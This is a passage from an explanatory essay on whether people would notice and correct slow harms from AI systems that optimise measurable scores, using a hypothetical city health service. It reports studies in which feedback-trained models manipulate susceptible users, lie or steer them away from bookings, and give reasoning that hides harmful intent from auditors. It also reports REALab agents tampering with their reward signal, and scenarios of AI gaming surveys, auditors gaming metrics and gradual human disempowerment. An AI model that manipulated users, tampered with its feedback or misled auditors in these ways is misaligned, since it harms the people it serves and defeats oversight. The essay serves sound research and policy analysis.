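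The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice.

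Tests for flattery and toxic language often found little or no change in the manipulative models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. The models' written reasoning was also misleading, since it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An auditor who checked the city system's reasoning for bad intentions might find only good ones.

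The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where manipulation would be rewarded. They got similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. However, today's systems are far more capable, and their developers train them differently.

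Some evidence comes from a 2024 study of human evaluators by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite. Training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. The high ratings that Claude users gave to potentially disempowering conversations are consistent with this result, but they don't show that training caused the problem.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics change what people believe and do. The council would need both measurements, because a rare tactic can be very effective even if more common ones don't work at all.

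*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility to manipulation depended on the situation. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which lasted at least a week, and people who were exposed repeatedly tended to recover less. So the council couldn't protect residents just by identifying a gullible 2%, because others might become susceptible when they were frightened or in a hurry.

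### Which changes are legitimate?

Influencing what people want can't be wrong in itself, since a good physiotherapist changes what patients want. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems must avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones. That requires some way to tell the two kinds of change apart.

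Suppose a resident visited friends every week until the system cut the transport, and two years later the resident says they prefer to stay at home. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference if the resident stopped wanting to go out because they couldn't. The standard example is the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, argues that we can't justify keeping the grapes from the fox by saying the fox doesn't want them, because being unable to get them changed the fox's mind.

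Philosophers disagree about what makes such a preference suspect. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by Ingrid Robeyns, compares several answers. Elster objects to how the preference forms, when a person unconsciously gives up a desire because being unable to satisfy it is uncomfortable. Amartya Sen looks at people's actual circumstances, because someone hungry and ill may still be happy if they have learned to expect little. Martha Nussbaum lists things that everyone should be able to do or be, and distrusts a lack of interest in them if it comes from injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit. Serene Khader combines these concerns, calling a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would not have formed in better ones.

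The last three approaches would let the council question residents' satisfaction, but they would also make it easier for officials to overrule people. Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a lack of options for a psychological problem, miss a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. The resident may simply enjoy being at home. Robeyns cites a review by David Clark that found only limited evidence for widespread adaptation.

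Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is how the person appraises them. The argument fits some illnesses well. *Response shifting*, a 2026 review of interview studies, describes patients who lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment, which may be a sensible way to live with an incurable disease. The argument is a weaker defence of the city's system, which caused the loss and could restore the transport. The system may also have shaped both the resident's preference and the resident's appraisal of it, so people under plan B could approve of both.

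Ammann suggests looking at how much people directed the change themselves and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who comes to love jazz by choosing to listen to it for weeks passes this test, but someone who loves it because a cult pressured them does not. Someone whose recommendation feed gradually fills with jazz is somewhere in between, and most of the city's influence would probably be like that.

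This test seems the most practical for a council, because it doesn't require officials to decide how residents should live. Officials can check whether residents knew about a change, could refuse it and can still go back. For the resident who stays at home, the council could restore the transport for several months. If the resident starts visiting friends again, the preference for staying home was probably adaptive. If not, the result is less clear, because the friendships may have ended in the meantime.

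Asking for reasons would help too, because "I've come to love my garden" and "there's no point in asking" could both accompany a satisfaction score of 9. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes representing people's values, and how these might develop through reflection, instead of preferences alone. People's answers can also change at random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral judgements but not be swayed by random ones, which requires knowing what caused the change.

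### When feedback passes through the world

Records are open to the same kind of influence. Researchers usually train AI agents in simulations where the score reaches the agent through a channel it can't touch. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, removed that protection. In their model, the agent receives

D̃ = c(S, K, D)

where D is the true feedback, K is the question the agent asked, S is the state of the world, and c describes how the world can alter the answer on its way back. Since the agent's actions change S, they can also change the feedback.

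In one simulated 3D world, an agent's task was to collect apples. Its reward was stored as the distance between two blocks, which it could pick up. An agent trained on reward went straight to the blocks and moved them, ignoring the apples. A second agent, which followed advice about the value of each immediate action, mostly gathered apples but carried off a block whenever it was next to one. A third learned by imitating demonstrations and left the blocks alone.

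The second agent's behaviour should worry the council most, because it did its job properly until it had an opportunity to misbehave. A test in which it never came near the blocks would not have revealed the problem. The third agent's good behaviour is encouraging, but this was one simple task, and an agent that learns by imitation needs a good example to follow.

Kumar and colleagues also imagine an AI that manages an economy and influences surveys so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment doesn't. The city's system could do something similar without writing any false records. Suppose 60% of residents are satisfied. If satisfied and dissatisfied residents are equally likely to answer the survey, the council sees 60% satisfaction. If the system times its reminders so that 60% of satisfied residents reply but only 30% of dissatisfied ones do, the council sees 75%. The system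 could also cut recorded days in hospital by moving the same patients to a building that the records class as a hotel.

Such changes needn't be deliberate. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to keep the feedback accurate. They can measure the gap between the true value and the recorded one, but only because they built the world and know the true value. The council doesn't know the true value, so it can't measure the gap this way.

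Their model treats a change in people's preferences as another corrupted record. This helps in designing tests, because moving a block can represent either a changed preference or a corrupted record. But the model defines the true reward by a person's idealised preferences before any manipulation, so it assumes somebody has already decided which changes are legitimate.

### Judges the system can't influence

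One precaution is to have people outside the system measure residents' health directly, because self-reports can mislead. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared what people said about their health with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that self-reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. Healthier populations can even report more illness. Kerala has one of the highest life expectancies in India, but *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* shows that it consistently reports the most illness, with 294 cases per 1,000 people in 2018 compared with 79 nationally. Kerala's older population explains part of this, but Sen has cited the state to argue that people with better education and health care recognise more of their illnesses.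 Fewer complaints in the city could therefore mean that residents had stopped noticing what was wrong.

Independent measurement is expensive, but the council could use random samples. If the system mistreats 2% of residents, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The problem would be hard to recognise from a single case, so the council might want to sample 1,500 people, of whom about 30 would have been mistreated. Someone outside the system must choose the sample and contact the residents, because otherwise the system could prepare them for the visit.

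Some outcomes are also harder to influence. The system can't strengthen a resident's grip by persuasion or lower the number of deaths by rewording a survey. But these measures leave out much of what people care about, so they are more useful as checks on the score than as replacements for it.

For questions that need human judgement, the council could appoint a panel the system never interacts with. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can't exploit their individual weaknesses as it can with users. But it can still learn tactics that work on most raters. The council should therefore keep the panel's verdicts out of the system's training, and let the panel interview residents instead of relying on transcripts and records the system supplies.

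Panel members could come from the holdout group, whose standards the system has influenced less. They and other residents could rate the same invented lives, and comparing the ratings would show how far the other residents' standards had moved. But if the holdout group disapproves of how other residents live, the council can't assume the holdout group is right. Its members may have missed something worth learning, and they can make all the mistakes Khader describes.

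The council could go further and score the system by the standards residents would have had without it, which it can estimate from the holdout group. This is the natural shifts reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison. If those standards match residents' present ones, plan A gets 7 and plan B gets 5. The system then gains nothing by persuading people to expect less, but it also gets no credit for introducing them to a choir they come to love.

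An objective that doesn't reward influence may not penalise it either. If meal deliveries are so convenient that residents gradually lose interest in going out, the system gains nothing from that change but has no reason to prevent it. Penalising every such change would bring back the excessive caution of the constrained objective, under which the system might have to stop delivering meals.

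## Would people notice a slow harm and correct it in time?

Independent measurements can show the council that residents are worse off, but someone with the authority to act still has to believe the figures and think that acting is worthwhile. With past technologies, people have taken anywhere from a few days to most of a century to act on evidence of harm.

### Three harms and how long they lasted

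In 1923, American drivers began buying petrol with added lead, which stopped engines from knocking. By 1924, workers who made the additive were dying of lead poisoning, so people knew early that large doses could kill. Everyone else received a much smaller dose, and one of its main effects was to make children slightly less intelligent than they would otherwise have been. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

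McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of the US population of 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. Petrol was a main source, and paint and pipes also contributed. No parent could have noticed a loss of 2.6 points in one child. But if everyone in a population loses that much, the share of people scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, rises from about 2.3% to 3.4%.

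Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. A West German company put it on sale in October 1957 and withdrew it in November 1961. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died as babies. Many were born with very short or missing limbs, a defect normally so rare that a doctor who saw several cases within a few months had good reason to look for a cause.

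In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and gave dangerous advice about medicines. Users could see the fault in a single reply, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within a few days. OpenAI said its usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

| | Leaded petrol | Thalidomide | ChatGPT update |
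|---|---|---|---|
| Time on sale | 73 years in the United States | Four years in West Germany | A few days |
| Estimated damage | 824 million IQ points, counting all sources of lead | About 10,000 children with birth defects | Unknown |
| Time before harm showed | Years | Months | Minutes |
| Cases needed to raise suspicion | Thousands, with careful measurement | A handful | One |
| What replaced it | New fuel, engines and refinery equipment | Other sedatives | The previous version |

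People corrected the harm from lead more slowly than the harm from thalidomide, even though lead affected far more people. Each child's loss from lead looked like ordinary variation, and by the time researchers could measure it, hardly any children were free of lead for comparison.

The difficulty of changing course also mattered. OpenAI could restore the earlier version from its own computers, whereas oil companies and car makers had built an industry around leaded fuel and defended it. Lead was eventually removed from petrol only partly because it harmed children. It also ruins catalytic converters, which US car makers began fitting widely in 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants, so new cars needed unleaded petrol.

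The city's telephone check-ups resemble leaded petrol more than the other two. They miss 1,000 cancers a year, and these take five years to show up. Suppose doctors then need two years to establish the cause, the council argues for three, and reopening the clinics takes two more. By then the check-ups have run for 12 years and missed 12,000 cancers. If the council had kept a comparison group and counted early diagnoses, it might have found the problem after one year instead of seven, and the total would be 6,000. Better measurement would not shorten the other five years, which depend on whether people can agree to act and whether the clinics can still be reopened.

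### A failure with no clear date

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a future in which those later stages never finish. He notes that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. For example, a campaign can try many messages and keep whichever one persuades Bob to vote for Alice. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because it has no quick way to measure success.

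Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Police forces get better at reducing complaints, companies at making profits, and legislators at seeming to solve problems. At first these results mostly reflect real improvements. Later, hiding police failures becomes easier than preventing crime.

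People notice some of this and respond by improving the measures and banning particular abuses. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to work out repairs themselves, so they use AI for that too, and judge that AI by measurable results. The city's council might buy a second system to audit the first, and score the auditor on the number of problems it resolves. The auditor would then score highest by finding many small problems that are easy to fix.

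Christiano thinks there may be no single point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether life was improving. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others. The second half of the post describes a more sudden ending, in which AI systems that have learned to seek influence fail or turn on people all at once. The slow decline could happen without this.

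The post describes a scenario and offers no data. One weakness is that chasing a measure often ends up hurting that same measure. For example, a company that maximises this year's revenue may go bankrupt next year. Competition and physical reality correct a lot of bad measurement in this way. They protect people less in the city, where residents can't switch to another health service and the harm may take ten years to show.

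### Why people might lose the power to correct it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could become unable to fix such a failure even if they saw it clearly. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces people in them. It doesn't require any AI system to disobey or to seek power. The argument has six steps:

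1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without people's work, money and cooperation.
3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
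4. Where an institution already profits from something that harms people, AI helps it to do more of it.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others.
6. If these losses continue together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

The second step matters most, because people rarely notice the influence they have just by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that pay for work has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep some of these people content. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd.

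Suppose the city council spends $1 billion a year, $700 million of which comes from taxes on residents' earnings. If poor health care drives away 2% of earners, the council loses $14 million, so a $5 million repair to the service pays for itself. Now suppose AI does most of the work and the companies that own AI systems pay most of the taxes, so that only $100 million comes from residents' earnings. Losing 2% of earners then costs the council $2 million, which is less than the cost of the repair. Residents can still vote for the repair, but the council no longer has a financial reason to make it.

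Kulveit and colleagues support this step by pointing to "rentier states", which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and are often less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is helpful but inconclusive, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Countries that already have strong institutions when they adopt AI might fare equally well. But Norway still needs its citizens to work as teachers, nurses and police officers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that would no longer need people for those jobs.

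### How one loss leads to another

One part of society can sometimes correct another, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also make things worse. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes.

A remedy can also create a new dependence. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. People could then pay their rent, but they would rely on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. This would shift power from the people to the government. Letting the government control what AI companies may say to people, to protect them from manipulation, carries a similar risk.

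None of this has to look like a decline. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer, safer and better cared for than today but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them. The city's scores would reveal absolute disempowerment but probably not relative disempowerment, since residents with no influence may still be well fed, satisfied and rarely in hospital.

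The last step, from loss of influence to permanent loss, is the least certain. Past regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs tended to collapse because they depended on those people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would end this dependence. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano likewise said that people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world", by which he mostly meant AI systems, would oppose it. These arguments suggest that a reversal would be very hard, but they don't show that every country would reach this point.

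Nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI by any route at roughly 3% this century. The gap mostly reflects different assumptions.

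### Markets, courts and voters

History gives some reason to expect that people would correct a harm. After thalidomide, the US Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to show that a drug works before selling it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Most powerful technologies have also done far more good than harm, and the worse a harm becomes, the more people have a reason to stop it. AI could also help by finding patterns in health records that nobody has had time to look for.

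The record of corrected harms is less reassuring than it seems, because it leaves out any harms that are still undetected. The corrections also relied on people outside the responsible organisation, such as doctors, journalists and voters, who had reasons to expose the harm and enough influence to be heard.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. These are opinions, and the same split between who is vulnerable and who is responsible exists for food and aircraft, which are mostly safe. But they are safe because passengers, customers and courts can make failure expensive for the people responsible. Gradual disempowerment would weaken that pressure.

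Institutions still need people today, so this reply is strongest for harms that people discover in the next few years. It is weaker for harms that appear after institutions stop needing the people they harm.

### Is AI spreading slowly enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have time to adapt. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect great changes. They expect these changes to take decades, however quickly the models improve, because developers have to turn new AI methods into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to reorganise around them.

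Their main precedent is electricity. Factories saw little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old, but the argument depends more on how slowly organisations change than on how many people use AI.

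Safety concerns slow adoption further in dangerous areas, but they did not stop hospitals from using a flawed tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the tool, which was made by the health-records company Epic. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The case shows why hospitals should be careful with complex models, but they were already using this one when its failure came to light.

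In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that harm arises when people use AI, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and say it matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They also admit that AI's social effects are hard to predict. The spread of AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can reinforce surprised most observers.

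This is a good answer to anyone who expects society to change overnight, but a weaker one to slow harm, because time helps only if people learn something during it. Leaded petrol spread over decades, which left plenty of time to react, but the delay mainly meant that more children breathed in lead. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Electricity replaced muscle and steam, but factories still needed people to run them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a technology that removes that need, whether quickly or slowly.

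National averages are also a poor guide to any one place. A council can hand over its health service with a single contract, even if most of the country's organisations take 30 years to do the same.

Governments must also use the time well. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote of preparations for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." A later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, is less optimistic. It defends resilience over restrictions on AI companies and points out that software makers dealt with computer worms by finding and patching flaws, without anyone limiting access to the internet. But it calls US policy on resilience "underwhelming", even on measures that people with opposing views of AI support. Computer worms also crashed machines within hours, so everyone knew there was something to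 repair.

### Would AI advisers warn people?

If AI systems become very capable and are aligned in intent, people could ask them whether something is going wrong. Carl Shulman made a version of this argument in the comments under Christiano's post. He wrote that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation by websites that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he argued, they would lose nearly all control. He therefore doubted that a long, slow decline would be stable.

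Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano sounded more hopeful than the post might suggest. He thought the most typical outcome was that people solve enough of alignment to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought AI systems would probably still avoid obvious wrongs such as killing people, and the remaining problems would be too complicated for people to see in a video of what the systems were doing.

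Good advisers would help the city a great deal. An adviser with no stake in the council's scores might have asked in the first month who was looking at patients' skin. But it could warn only about harms it had evidence of, and when the telephone calls began, all the evidence supported them. Someone would also have to act on its warning. In the budget example, an adviser could truthfully tell the council both that residents were suffering and that the repair would cost more than it saved.

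Großmann raises a different problem. AI systems can each behave well and still produce a bad result together. Suppose half of 100,000 residents who need an appointment have a personal AI assistant. Each assistant holds three provisional bookings to get its owner a convenient time. That makes 150,000 bookings for 120,000 places, so residents without an assistant find nothing free. No assistant has done anything its owner would object to. Großmann notes that many institutions depend on such requests taking effort, and AI removes that effort.

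Even one system can create a harmful loop from accurate records. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues on software that sends police wherever officers have recorded the most crime. More officers record more crime, which then seems to justify sending still more. The same could happen with the city's nurses. Suppose two districts are equally ill, but by chance the first has 55 nurses and the second has 45, and each nurse finds ten new patients a year. The records will list 550 new patients in the first district and 450 in the second. If the system moves ten nurses a year to the district with more recorded illness, the second district will have none left after five moves.

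In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, groups of AI agents were better than single agents at reaching business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. The groups were built from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. De Marzo and colleagues gave each simulated agent a default opinion and found that pressure to conform could push the whole population to the opposite one.

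Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies do show that good behaviour in one system doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group, which is enough to reject the idea that aligning each system would make society safe. They don't show that groups of aligned systems would usually do more harm than good. An adviser that knew about the nurse loop could easily break it by sending a few nurses to districts at random.

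Großmann also accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people and institutions stand between AI and its effects, but replies that institutions adapt to AI too. A clinic that receives too many automated bookings might require everyone to book through an AI assistant, and residents who had managed without one would then need one.

### Were institutions on people's side to begin with?

Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, which many people would dispute. In 2014 Gilens and Page compared government decisions on 1,779 US policy questions with what different groups wanted. Once they had accounted for the influence of wealthy people and organised interest groups, average citizens seemed to have almost no influence on policy. Other political scientists have challenged the finding, partly because rich and middle-income Americans want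 the same thing on most questions.

If Gilens and Page are right, people have less influence to lose than the argument suggests, and AI might be only a small part of the problem. But this objection weakens the optimists' case more. Kulveit and colleagues say they aren't calling present institutions just, and their argument assumes only that people have some leverage because institutions need them. Optimists who expect courts and elections to correct a slow harm must assume that those institutions already work fairly well. Weak institutions would also notice the harm later and give in sooner to whoever profits from it.

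### What to watch for

New AI capabilities alone will not decide between these views. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough is no reason to doubt their position, nor a disappointing model a reason to accept it, because their claim is about how society absorbs technology. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. METR recently judged that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. This is therefore some evidence against their position, though they would answer that hospitals and courts will still change slowly.

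Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. These measures would show whether people's role is shrinking. To show whether people are losing the ability to correct mistakes, researchers would also have to look at what happens after someone finds a mistake.

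| What to observe | Would favour correction in time | Would favour gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Schools where homework improves but exam results fall after students adopt AI | They change how students use AI within a few years | They keep citing the homework scores |
| Pay for work as a share of the US economy | It stays near 60%, or it falls and people keep their political influence | It falls a long way and governments respond less to voters |
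| Governments that come to live mainly on taxes from AI companies | Public services stay as good as elsewhere | Services and civil rights get worse |
| Popular AI services that independent studies find harmful | Public bodies withdraw them | Public bodies want to withdraw them but have no staff or alternative left |
| AI advisers that report harms their owners would prefer to ignore | Officials act on the warnings | Owners replace the advisers, or officials do nothing |

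The school results are the most useful in the near future because evidence of a possible slow harm already exists and schools can still act on it cheaply. If they take ten years to respond to falling exam marks, a faster response to something less visible seems unlikely.

Most of the other signs would appear only after reversing course had become difficult. A city could get earlier evidence by handing one service back to its staff for a month every year and recording how long the change took and how well residents did. If the change took longer and residents did worse each year, the council would know it was losing the ability to reverse its decision while it still had the authority to do so.
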